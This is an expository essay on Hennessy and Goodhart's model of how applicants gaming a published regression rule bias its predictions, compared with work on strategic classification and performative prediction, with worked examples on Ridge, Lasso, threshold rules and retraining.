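# Hennessy and Goodhart's model of gamed predictions, compared with strategic classification and performative prediction

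## How gaming biases a prediction rule: the Hennessy–Goodhart model

A prediction rule is a formula that uses facts about a person to forecast something about them. In credit scoring, for example, a lender uses the records of past borrowers to find which facts (such as income or the number of open credit lines) correlated with repayment, gives each fact a weight, and scores new applicants with the result. Statisticians call the facts covariates, or features, and they call the thing being forecast the outcome.

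Applicants who know the weights in a score can game it. Suppose the lender publishes its scoring rule, and the score rises with the number of credit lines because past borrowers with several lines repaid more often. An applicant can now open two lines they have no use for, which raises their score without changing their chance of repaying. If enough people do this, the lender will approve applicants it would have refused had it seen their records without the extra lines. Economists call it manipulation when an applicant spends money or effort on a change like this that doesn't affect the outcome.

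### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The worry is older than machine learning. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984, Goodhart called Britain's experience after it changed how it managed its money supply in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks were then choosing a monetary aggregate, or measure of the money in circulation, to steer by, and each chose the one with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart recalled telling a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. Other writers have since applied the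 law to so many kinds of failure that its meaning has perhaps become ambiguous, as Manheim and Garrabrant noted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018).

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas gave the argument that Goodhart's remark had lacked. According to Lucas, the equations that economists estimate from past data describe people making their best choices under the policies of the time. A new policy changes those choices, and therefore the equations. A model can thus forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies that nobody has tried. Lucas thought economists had some hope of working out how people would respond if a government announced its policy as a rule that people understood. A published credit score is a rule of that kind.

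### Two economists and their neighbours

Goodhart returned to his law almost fifty years later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which applies it to the regressions that lenders and insurers now fit with machine learning. Christopher Hennessy is a professor of finance who works on information economics and credit risk, according to London Business School's profile *Christopher Hennessy*. Goodhart was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England for seventeen years before joining the London School of Economics in 1985, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Charles Goodhart*. Their model is structural, meaning that it includes what people want, what they can do and what they give up by doing it, so anyone can compute how people would respond to an untried rule.

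Other researchers had already studied this problem. Computer scientists, among them Moritz Hardt and colleagues in 2016, study strategic classification, the design of yes-or-no rules for people who will alter their features to get a yes. Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers any prediction that changes the data on which it will later be judged. Economists such as Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight a rule should give to information that people can distort. Hennessy and Goodhart discuss Hardt's paper and several of the economic ones, but do not cite Perdomo's.

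### Regression, Ridge and Lasso

A linear regression predicts an outcome by starting from a fixed number, the intercept, and adding each covariate multiplied by its own slope. If the slope on the number of credit lines is 2, one more line raises the prediction by 2. Ordinary regression uses the intercept and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and actual outcomes.

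That works badly when there are many covariates and few records. The slopes then follow accidents of the sample, a failure called overfitting, and another sample would have produced quite different ones. The usual remedy is to shrink the slopes toward zero, which adds some systematic error (bias) but reduces instability (variance), and is often worthwhile. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared slopes, and lasso limits the sum of their absolute values. One can write either limit as a penalty added to the squared gaps or as a budget that the slopes may not exceed. Each penalty has a matching budget, and a heavier penalty means a tighter budget.

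In the evenly sampled design of Eliaz and Spiegler's *Incentive-Compatible Estimators* (2018), Ridge divides every slope by the same number, while Lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each slope and sets any slope smaller than that amount to zero. If the raw slopes are 3 and 0.5, a Ridge penalty that halves them leaves 1.5 and 0.25. A Lasso penalty that subtracts 1 leaves 2 and 0, so the second covariate drops out of the rule.

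Statisticians have two standard reasons for using these methods. The first is that they reduce variance in exchange for some bias. The second is Bayesian. Ridge gives the most probable slopes if one's prior belief about them is a bell curve centered on zero, and Lasso does the same if the prior has a sharp peak at zero. Neither reason involves gaming, and Hennessy and Goodhart asked whether gaming gives a third reason to use these methods.

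### The model

The model has two groups of people, a historical cohort and a future one. In both, the outcome is the same linear function of the true covariates plus random noise. The statistician has clean data on the historical cohort, because no rule yet applied to those people and they had no reason to manipulate. For the future cohort, the statistician sees only reported covariates, each equal to the true value plus whatever the person has added.

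The statistician first posts a prediction rule. People in the future cohort read it, decide how much to manipulate each covariate, and receive their predictions. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game because one side commits to a move and the other responds. Each person wants the highest predicted outcome after subtracting the cost of manipulation. They don't care whether the prediction is accurate, just as a loan applicant wants the loan whether or not the lender's forecast is right. The statistician knows the cost function, which is convex, so each further unit of manipulation costs more than the one before.

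The next section covers a sophisticated statistician, who uses this knowledge to post a rule that already allows for gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart begin with a naive statistician, who fits a rule on clean data and posts it unchanged. Goodhart bias is the error that manipulation then adds to the predictions.

Suppose first that costs are absolute, so that they depend only on the size of the change. Adding an amount $a$ to a covariate costs

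$$\frac{c}{g}\,|a|^{g}, \qquad c>0,\ g>1.$$

The parameter $c$ scales the cost of all manipulation, and the exponent $g$ controls how steeply that cost rises with the amount of manipulation. With $g = 2$, the cost is quadratic.

Now take a covariate with a posted slope $p$ above zero. One more unit of manipulation raises the person's prediction by $p$, however much they have already added. The same unit costs them $c\,a^{g-1}$, which grows with $a$. They keep adding until the two are equal:

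$$a = \left(\frac{p}{c}\right)^{1/(g-1)}.$$

If the slope is negative, they lower the covariate by the corresponding amount, which also raises the prediction. The formula doesn't include the person's true covariate, so everyone who faces the same costs makes the same change.

The naive statistician posts the clean slope, so $p = b$. Each covariate then adds its slope times its manipulation to the prediction, and the total over all covariates is the Goodhart bias:

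$$\text{bias} = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{c_j}\right)^{1/(g-1)} |b_j|^{\,g/(g-1)}.$$

Hennessy and Goodhart show this in Lemma 1, along with the result that each person's manipulation costs equal $1/g$ of the bias. The bias is never negative. A larger slope increases it in two ways, by giving people more reason to manipulate and by giving more weight to whatever they add. With quadratic costs and $c = 1$, doubling a slope quadruples its contribution to the bias.

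As a running example, let the clean rule be $5 + x$, with one covariate, $c = 1$ and $g = 2$. The slope is 1, so everyone adds 1 to their reported $x$. Someone whose true $x$ is 3 should receive a prediction of 8, but they report 4 and receive 9. Every prediction is 1 too high, and each person incurs a cost of 1/2 from gaming.

The harm depends on how the lender uses the score. If it funds the hundred highest-scoring applicants, it still picks the same hundred it would have without gaming, because everyone's score has risen by the same amount. The only loss is what the applicants spent. But if it approves everyone who scores above 8, it approves too many. The ranking stays the same only because everyone in the model has the same costs.

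### What penalties do to the bias

When costs are quadratic with the same $c$ for every covariate, the bias equals the sum of the squared slopes divided by $c$. If Ridge caps this sum at $t$ and the regression reaches the cap, the bias is $t/c$ and each person's cost is $t/(2c)$. This is the first half of Hennessy and Goodhart's Proposition 1.

The second half concerns Lasso and needs a stranger cost function, in which $g$ grows without limit. As it does, $|a|^g$ tends to zero for changes smaller than one unit and to infinity for larger ones. People can therefore move each covariate by almost one unit at almost no cost, but hardly any further. Everyone moves every covariate with a nonzero slope by about one unit, whatever the size of the slope, so the bias tends to the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the Lasso budget. The table uses a rule with slopes of 3 and 0.5 and $c = 1$. Its squared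 slopes sum to 9.25 and its absolute slopes to 3.5.

| Cost exponent g | Change where the slope is 3 | Change where the slope is 0.5 | Total bias | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 9.25 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 5.55 | 1.85 |
| 11 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.81 | 0.35 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 3.53 | 0.03 |

The last column is relevant to the welfare of the people being scored. In the Lasso limit, the waste almost disappears, although the predictions are still wrong.

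In the abstract held in London Business School's repository, which probably belongs to an earlier draft, Hennessy and Goodhart claimed an economic foundation for the penalties. They wrote of quadratic costs "micro-founding Ridge", with Lasso following in the limit. Economists micro-found a method by deriving it from the choices of individuals. The published abstract omits the phrase and states only that the bias is proportional to the penalization. In the article, Hennessy and Goodhart call tighter budgets a "rough method" for reducing the bias.

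The weaker wording is the right one, though the stronger claim has something in it. Write $e$ for the error that the clean rule would make on true covariates and $B$ for the Goodhart bias. The squared error is then

$$(e + B)^2 = e^2 + 2eB + B^2.$$

Statisticians ordinarily choose a penalty to minimise the first term, averaged over people. Gaming adds the other two terms. If the clean rule is right on average, the cross term vanishes and the loss from gaming is $B^2$, which with quadratic costs depends on the slopes only through the sum of their squares. A statistician who could respond to gaming only by shrinking slopes would then do best with a Ridge regression that has a heavier penalty than overfitting alone would require. But if the clean rule predicts too low on average, gaming raises the predictions and offsets part of the shortfall, so tightening the budget can make them worse.

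For the rule $5 + x$, suppose that the true covariate has a variance of 1 and that the statistician resets the intercept so that clean predictions stay right on average. Leaving the slope at 1 does not worsen the fit, but gaming then creates a bias of 1, so the average squared error is 1, leaving out the noise that no rule can predict. Shrinking the slope to $b$ gives an error of $(1-b)^2 + b^4$, where the first term comes from poorer fit and the second from gaming. The best slope is about 0.59, which reduces the error to about 0.29. Keeping the slope at 1 and subtracting 1 from every prediction would reduce it to zero, and a statistician who knows $c$ well enough to choose the best slope knows enough to do this. Hennessy and Goodhart conclude more generally that one can remove the bias directly and leave the penalty alone.

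The usual way of choosing a penalty would not find the slope of 0.59 either. Statisticians normally use cross-validation, in which they fit the rule on part of the data and test it on the rest. Here both parts come from the historical cohort, so neither contains manipulated covariates. With plenty of this clean data there is little overfitting to correct, and cross-validation would leave the slope close to 1 and the bias unchanged. In the repository abstract, Hennessy and Goodhart warned that standard cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias. Unfortunately, they dropped the warning from the published abstract, although it is probably the most useful point in the paper for people who build scores professionally.

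The match between bias and penalty is also more fragile than Proposition 1 suggests. The Ridge result requires every covariate to have the same manipulation cost per unit. If misstating income is easy and lengthening a credit history is hard, the bias puts more weight on the squared slope on income, whereas ordinary Ridge weights all squared slopes equally. The Lasso result depends on units of measurement, because it assumes that people can change each covariate by up to one unit at almost no cost, but by no more than that. Measuring income in thousands of dollars therefore assumes that applicants can inflate it by $1,000 at almost no cost, while measuring it in dollars assumes that they can inflate it by only $1. If costs depend on the change as a share of the true value, the bias differs from person to person and its link with either penalty largely disappears.

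Regressions produce Goodhart bias with or without a penalty, and an unpenalized regression usually produces more because its slopes are larger. Penalties matter here because they cap the bias. The published abstract could mislead on this point, since Hennessy and Goodhart present the model there as showing how penalized regressions "generate Goodhart bias".

### When the penalty itself is the reason to misreport

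People can have a reason to misreport to a statistician who uses penalized regression, even when the statistician is trying to serve them. Eliaz and Spiegler (2019), in *The Model Selection Curse*, considered a statistician who takes an action on a person's behalf, such as choosing a dose of medicine or a page of online content. Both want the action to be as close as possible to the person's ideal. The person reports one yes-or-no characteristic. The statistician has a small sample of other people, one with the characteristic and one without, and runs a regression that drops the characteristic unless its estimated effect is large enough to justify the penalty for including it.

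A person's report about a characteristic matters only if the regression keeps that characteristic. When deciding what to report, the person should therefore consider only the cases in which it is kept, and those may be exactly the cases in which noise has inflated its estimated effect. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

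In a numerical example of their construction, the true effect of the characteristic is 1, so the ideal action is 0 for people without it and 1 for people with it. Each observation in the sample carries noise of −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4, which averages zero. The estimated effect can then be 1, 5 or −3. The penalty keeps the characteristic in the prediction rule only if the estimate is at least 4 in absolute value, which happens only when it is 5. The statistician then chooses 4 for people who report the characteristic and −1 for people who deny it. For someone who has it, the action misses their ideal of 1 by 3 if they tell the truth and by 2 if they lie, so they should lie.

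Hennessy and Goodhart cite this as a result about Lasso. The proof uses a fixed penalty for including a variable and no Lasso term, though Eliaz and Spiegler add that it extends to mixtures of the two. The result also requires asymmetric noise. Honesty is always best when there is one characteristic and the noise is symmetric around zero. It is also always best when there is no penalty and there are equal numbers of observations on each side. Asymmetric noise is plausible in practice. In their longer version, Eliaz and Spiegler imagine a sample of stroke patients who were treated late by varying amounts, so the records exaggerate the dose a promptly treated patient would need. More data would not necessarily help, because in a large sample the rule may include the characteristic despite the penalty only when the noise has been extreme.

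The two models have opposite implications for how a statistician should set penalties. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people want a high prediction, and a heavier penalty reduces what they gain from manipulating. In the large-sample version of Eliaz and Spiegler's example, people want an accurate prediction, and a heavier penalty for including the characteristic widens the range of true effects for which they benefit from lying.

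## Correcting the rule before anyone games it

A statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can do better than just shrink the slopes. They can work out how people would respond to a rule before posting it, and then post one that, after everyone has gamed it, gives each person the prediction the clean rule would have given for their true covariates. Hennessy and Goodhart call such a rule manipulation-proof, which is a little misleading because people still manipulate.

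The general method has three steps:

1. Pick candidate values for the intercept and the slopes.
2. Go through the clean data and change each person's covariates by whatever amount they would have chosen had they faced the candidate rule.
3. Check how well the candidate predicts the actual outcomes from these altered covariates, add any penalty, and keep the candidate with the lowest total.

The second step is a calculation that needs the cost function. In the body of the article, Hennessy and Goodhart check the method only for absolute and relative costs. They hope it will also work for other costs and for people who differ from one another.

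### Absolute costs: lower the intercept

Under absolute costs everyone makes the same change, so the second step shifts a covariate by the same constant for the whole cohort and leaves the best slope unchanged. It follows, as Proposition 2 in the article states, that the corrected rule keeps the clean slopes, penalized or not, and lowers the intercept by the Goodhart bias. In the running example, the rule $5 + x$ becomes $4 + x$. Someone whose true $x$ is 3 still reports 4, but now receives the correct prediction of 8.

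### Relative costs: change the slope

For data such as financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart think that costs more plausibly depend on the change as a share of the true value. A firm with sales of $100 million can probably hide an extra $1 million more easily than a firm with sales of $2 million can. For a positive covariate $x$, they set the cost of a change $a$ at

$$\frac{c}{g}\left|\frac{a}{x}\right|^{g}x,$$

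and people facing a positive slope $p$ then inflate $x$ by the share $(p/c)^{1/(g-1)}$. With $g = 2$ and $c = 1$, the naive rule $5 + x$ leads everyone to double their $x$. Someone with a true value of 3 gets 11 instead of 8, while someone with a true value of 1 gets 7 instead of 6, and no single cut in the intercept can fix both errors. With several covariates the naive rule can also change the ranking. Slopes of 3 and 0.5 act on the true covariates like slopes of 12 and 0.75, so the first covariate counts sixteen times as much as the second instead of six times.

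Proposition 4 leaves the intercept alone and replaces each clean slope $b$ with a posted slope $p$ that has the same effect once people have responded. With quadratic costs, the posted slope solves

$$p + \frac{p^2}{c} = b.$$

For $b = c = 1$ this gives $p = 0.618$. (The other root, −1.618, would make people report negative values.) Everyone inflates $x$ by 61.8%, so someone with a true value of 3 reports about 4.85. Multiplying that by 0.618 gives 3 again, and the prediction is 8.

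Hennessy and Goodhart summarize this result by saying that slopes shift downward, which makes a negative slope steeper. Suppose the covariate is debt, with a clean slope of −0.2 and $c = 1$. Applicants understate their debts, so each reported dollar stands for more than one true dollar, and the statistician has to post a steeper slope, about −0.276. A slope of −0.724 would also work, but applicants would then hide 72% of what they owe.

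If the clean slope is below $-c/4$, no posted slope can reproduce its effect once people hide debt. Facing a slope of $-q$, people hide a share $q/c$ of their debt, which leaves an effect of size $q(1 - q/c)$. This is largest at $q = c/2$, where it equals $c/4$. With a steeper slope, people hide so much debt that the effect shrinks. The three-step method still gives an answer in this case, although Proposition 4 does not. With one covariate and no penalty, the method gives $q = c/2$, which brings the effect as close to the clean slope as the statistician can get.

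The two procedures also treat penalties differently. Hennessy and Goodhart write that under relative costs the three-step method leads back to Proposition 4, but in general this is true only without a penalty. Proposition 4 starts from a penalized fit on true covariates and then converts the slopes, whereas the three-step method penalizes the posted slopes. With $b = c = 1$ again, a Ridge penalty of 1, and squared variation in $x$ that sums to 1, the penalized clean fit has a slope of 0.5, which converts to a posted slope of 0.366. The three-step method gives a posted slope of 0.5, which has an effect of 0.75 after gaming. With a single covariate the difference is harmless, because a statistician can reach the same rule either way by tuning the penalty. With several covariates, the procedures can divide the shrinkage differently among them. The Bayesian reading of Ridge favors Proposition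 4, because the prior concerns the effects of the true covariates.

### Yes-or-no rules

Computer scientists had worked out a correction for scores that lead to a yes-or-no decision several years earlier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who reads it and may alter their features at a cost. The Jury wants to accept exactly those people whose original features qualify them. The Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so they will alter their features to gain acceptance if the cost is less than 2. In the motivating example, a school favors applicants from homes with many books because such children tend to do well, and parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books.

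The main result is for separable costs, which have the form

$$\max\{0,\; u(y) - v(x)\},$$

where $x$ is the profile a person starts with and $y$ the one they end with. For books, $u$ and $v$ can both be the price of the whole collection, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

With separable costs, the Jury only has to choose one number. Anyone who games will move to the accepted profile with the lowest $u(y)$, so who gets in depends only on that lowest value. The Jury therefore loses nothing by considering only rules that accept every profile with $u(y)$ above some threshold. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose true status the Jury knows and, for each threshold that could make a difference, works out who would reach it at a cost below 2. It then keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes. A sample of $m$ people gives at most $m + 1$ thresholds to try, so the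 algorithm is fast.

Suppose the truly qualified are those with $x$ above 10, each extra unit of $x$ costs 1, and acceptance is worth 2. If the Jury posts a bar of 10, everyone above 8 will get in, so it should post 12 instead. People above 10 can reach 12 for less than 2, and people at or below 10 have no reason to try.

With several features and linear costs, the posted rule weights each feature by the cost of changing it, regardless of how well the feature predicts, and the sample determines only the threshold. This is because the cost function lets people offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another, so the Jury can rely only on the weighted total. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people bear a separate cost for changing each covariate, and the posted slopes still reflect what the covariates predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well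 as the best possible rule under their cost function, but even that rule will be bad if the features that are costly to change predict poorly.

Both corrections assume that the designer knows the costs of gaming and shifts the rule by the amount of gaming she expects. The Jury raises its threshold from 10 to 12, and Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician lowers the intercept from 5 to 4. Quadratic costs fall outside the separable class because the cost of the next unit depends on how far a person has already moved. Hennessy and Goodhart still get exact formulas for them because, in their model, the payoff rises linearly with the prediction and everybody responds in the same way. Under a yes-or-no rule, only people just below the threshold have any reason to move, and they move by different amounts.

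Hennessy and Goodhart write that Hardt and colleagues "only consider costs" of the separable form, and Gamba and Hennessy (2024) repeat the claim in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. The claim is mistaken, because Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable functions, as when a person has several ways to game and uses the one with the lowest cost. They also prove that every cost function on a finite population has this form. However, the number of separable functions can be as large as the square of the population size, and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with that number.

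### Where the correction gets hard

For general costs, there is probably no fast way to avoid this. Hardt and colleagues proved that getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof covers costs that behave like ordinary distances and a Jury that already knows who is qualified. Accepting one profile also lets in everyone who can imitate it at low cost, so the Jury has to consider combinations of profiles.

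One fallback is to start with some rule and keep switching single profiles between accept and reject for as long as this helps. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that even finding a rule that no single switch can improve is PLS-hard. A fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem in PLS, a large class of local-search problems. Both results concern the worst case, and a lender's actual costs may make the problem much easier. According to *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), a family of rules that is learnable from ordinary samples can also become unlearnable once people respond strategically, even when costs are very simple.

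In practice the assumed costs will also be somewhat wrong, and Hardt and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They kept 15 features and gave each a rough cost, such as 1 for gaining followers and 0.1 for adding words. They set a high cost for removing a link because a spam message earns less without its link.

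Hardt and colleagues then deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong cost function. It assumed a linear cost with randomly disturbed weights, while the simulated spammers responded to a cost that included a squared-distance term, which is not separable. The algorithm still beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. A hybrid that mixed the standard classifier's weights into the assumed costs was often more accurate still, which makes sense because cost weights alone ignore how well each feature predicts. These results are weak evidence about real spammers, though, because the researchers calculated the gaming themselves and no spammer ever saw the rule.

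Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, arrived at essentially the three-step method for yes-or-no rules two years before Hennessy and Goodhart's article. They too compute how people would respond to a candidate rule, fit the rule to the altered data, and put any penalty on the posted rule. Their main difficulty was that a tiny change in the bar can make someone suddenly start or stop gaming, but modern fitting methods need responses that change smoothly. They therefore replaced the sharp yes-or-no with a smooth curve when computing responses. For a designer who is unsure of the costs of gaming, they suggest the rule that does best under the least favorable costs in a plausible range.

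Their method requires a score that is linear in whatever people can change. Most work in the field has a similar restriction. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) attributes this largely to convenience, because the best response to a linear rule has a simple formula, and reports little progress on other rules.

### Wasted effort

Under absolute costs, correcting the intercept makes the predictions right but doesn't reduce what anyone spends on gaming. When the rule is $4 + x$, the person with a true $x$ of 3 spends 1/2 on gaming and gets 8, the same as they would get if nobody could game. They would be worse off if they alone stopped, because an honest report would get them 7, a loss of 1 to save 1/2. Under relative costs, the correction changes how much people spend. Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.618 cuts everyone's costs by about 62%, while the steeper slope on debt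 nearly doubles them.

A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores these costs. In Proposition 3, Hennessy and Goodhart compare this statistician with a social planner who minimizes a weighted sum of prediction error and manipulation costs, assuming Ridge regression and the same absolute costs for everyone. The planner always chooses a heavier penalty than the statistician. Accuracy peaks at the statistician's preferred penalty, so a slightly heavier one barely reduces it, but it lowers the slopes, which noticeably reduces manipulation costs.

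In the running example, let $x$ have a variance of 1, and let the statistician always correct the intercept. A slope of 1 then gives no avoidable error, but each person bears a cost of 0.5. A planner who weights error and cost equally would minimize $(1-p)^2 + p^2/2$ and post a slope of 2/3. The squared error rises to 0.11, the cost falls to 0.22, and the total drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

Averaging models can also reduce the waste. Statisticians often fit several models, on resampled data or with different methods, and average their predictions, mainly to reduce variance. For linear models, this is the same as averaging the slopes. With quadratic absolute costs, each person's gaming cost depends on the sum of the squared slopes. Whenever the models' slopes differ, this sum is smaller for the averaged model than it is on average for the separate models. For example, if one model has slopes of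 1 and 0 and another has slopes of 0 and 1, each person's cost is 1/2 under either model and 1/4 under their average, which has two slopes of 1/2.

Hennessy and Goodhart give this halving as the largest possible saving from averaging two equally costly models, and say it occurs when the models use entirely different covariates, as can happen with Lasso. The saving can be larger if the models disagree about the sign of a slope. For example, slopes of 1 and −1 on the same covariate average to zero, so nobody would bother to manipulate that covariate.

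The most accurate rule can also be the most wasteful, because it can lead every borrower to manipulate. In one version of Gamba and Hennessy's model of credit risk, borrowers can either raise a covariate by a fixed amount or leave it alone, and the cost of raising it varies from borrower to borrower. Predictions are worse when only some borrowers raise it, because the lender can't tell who did. If the clean slope is low, the lender should post a flatter one to discourage manipulation. If the clean slope is high enough, the lender does best by posting an even steeper one, so that everyone manipulates, and lowering the intercept to correct for it.

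In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) studied how the Jury's correction affects qualified people. They define a rule's social burden as the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. The table uses the earlier Jury example, where applicants with $x$ above 10 are qualified, and is based on 100 evenly spread applicants per unit of $x$.

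| Posted bar | Unqualified people who get in | Total that qualified people pay | Total that unqualified people pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 11 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 12 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

In this example, total spending stays the same, but qualified people now do the spending instead of unqualified people. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary bar places a higher burden on qualified people, provided that it costs more to look more likely to qualify and nothing to look less likely. The most accurate rule places the highest burden on them, so the paper recommends that institutions usually choose a rule between that one and the ordinary bar. Accuracy and burden conflict more sharply here than in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, where lowering the intercept improves accuracy without harming anyone and the trade-off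 concerns only the slopes. However, easing the conflict may not require giving up much accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld added penalties that favor rules with better outcomes for the people being scored, and obtained much of the benefit with a small loss of accuracy.

The burden can also be unequal. If two groups have the same features but every change costs one group twice as much, that group's burden is twice as large, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. A gap also opens when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They calculated that raising the threshold for a loan would widen the gap in burden. The calculation assumes a constant cost per point of credit score, which they did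 not try to measure.

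## Correcting the rule by retraining, or by learning how people respond

The corrections in the previous section work only if the statistician knows what manipulation costs. A lender that doesn't know this can instead post a rule, see what applicants report and who repays, and fit the rule again. Or it can post several rules, estimate from the reports how people react to them, and calculate the correction. Computer scientists study both approaches as performative prediction.

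### Stable and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, begin with what they call the distribution map. For any rule $r$ that someone might post, the map gives $D(r)$, the data that will appear once that rule is in use. The map covers any reason for the change. Applicants may game the rule, or a forecast of default may lead the bank to charge an interest rate so high that the borrower does default. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss, such as squared error, on the data that the rule itself brings about:

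$$\mathrm{PR}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(r)}\big[\ell(z;r)\big].$$

Here $z$ is one person's covariates and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule best fits the data that its own use produces, so a lender who refits it on current data gets the same rule.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because the lender needs only the data it already has. To confirm that a rule is optimal, it would have to know what people would do under every other rule. In the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the rule even when a better one exists.

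An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. A coin comes in two types, and the forecast affects how it lands. Suppose the first type lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2r$ when the forecast is $0.5 + r$, and the second type is its mirror image. The stable rule has $r = 0.25$. It forecasts 75% for the first type, and 75% of those coins land heads. The optimal rule has $r = 1/3$. It forecasts 83% for the first type, and 77% of those coins land heads. Its squared error is still lower than the stable rule's (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

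Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that when forecasts affect outcomes but not covariates, one can always find well-calibrated, stable predictions efficiently, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to the forecast. But such predictions can also have the highest performative risk available. If each outcome occurs with exactly the published probability, a forecast of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and has a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 100% for everyone would have no error.

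Low performative risk isn't always desirable either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict death. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks accurate. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general objection that minimizing performative risk ignores how the rule affects the population. Hennessy and Goodhart avoid this problem by assuming that manipulation never changes the outcome.

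### When retraining settles

Retraining means posting a rule, collecting the data it brings about, posting the rule that fits those data best, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable rule under a condition on three quantities:

- The sensitivity $s$ limits how far the data move when the rule changes. If the rule's parameters move by a distance of 1, the data move by at most $s$, measured by the average distance one would have to shift people's records to turn the old data into the new.
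- The strong convexity $k$ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. A high $k$ means that the best-fitting rule is clearly better than its neighbors.
- The smoothness constant $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

If $s < k/L$, the distance to the stable rule $r_S$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\|r_t-r_S\|\le\left(\frac{sL}{k}\right)^t\|r_0-r_S\|.$$

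When $sL/k$ is 1/2, for example, each round at least halves the remaining distance to the stable rule. With limited samples, the guarantee requires $s$ to be below half of $k/L$, and retraining ends up only near the stable rule.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs all of its conditions. Suppose the rule is a single number $r$, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is $1 + sr$. Here $k = L$, so the limit on $s$ is 1. With $s = 1/2$, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With $s = 2$, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing. If the loss is a straight line in $r$, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small $s$ is. A loss with a kink can cause similar jumps. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, point out that the standard results require the loss to be strongly convex in the model's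 parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

A stable rule may not exist if the outcome changes discontinuously with the prediction. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that if an outcome between 0 and 1 depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication and so be stable.

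Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far a stable rule $r_S$ can be from an optimal rule $r_O$:

$$\|r_O-r_S\|\le\frac{2Ms}{k},$$

where $M$ is the most the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit. If people respond only weakly, a lender loses little by settling for stability.

They tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset. The simulated lender used a logistic regression with a Ridge penalty to predict default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. In a version with two features, it converged at $s = 25$ and oscillated at $s = 100$.

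The theorem is therefore quite cautious. Of the four sensitivities in the main experiment (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000), only the lowest met its condition. The highest are also extreme, because Perdomo and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. At $s = 100$, a slope of 0.1 leads everyone to move that feature by ten standard deviations. The experiment shows how retraining behaves when people respond as assumed, but not how strongly real borrowers respond.

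### Retraining in Hennessy and Goodhart's model

The simulated applicants respond as Hennessy and Goodhart assume for quadratic absolute costs. They change a covariate by its posted slope $p$ divided by $c$, and they change it downward because a lower predicted risk of default is better for them. Raising the slope by 1 therefore moves everyone's covariate by $1/c$, so $s = 1/c$. With a cost exponent of 3 instead of 2, people change a covariate by $\sqrt{p/c}$, which rises infinitely steeply at $p = 0$, so no finite $s$ describes the response.

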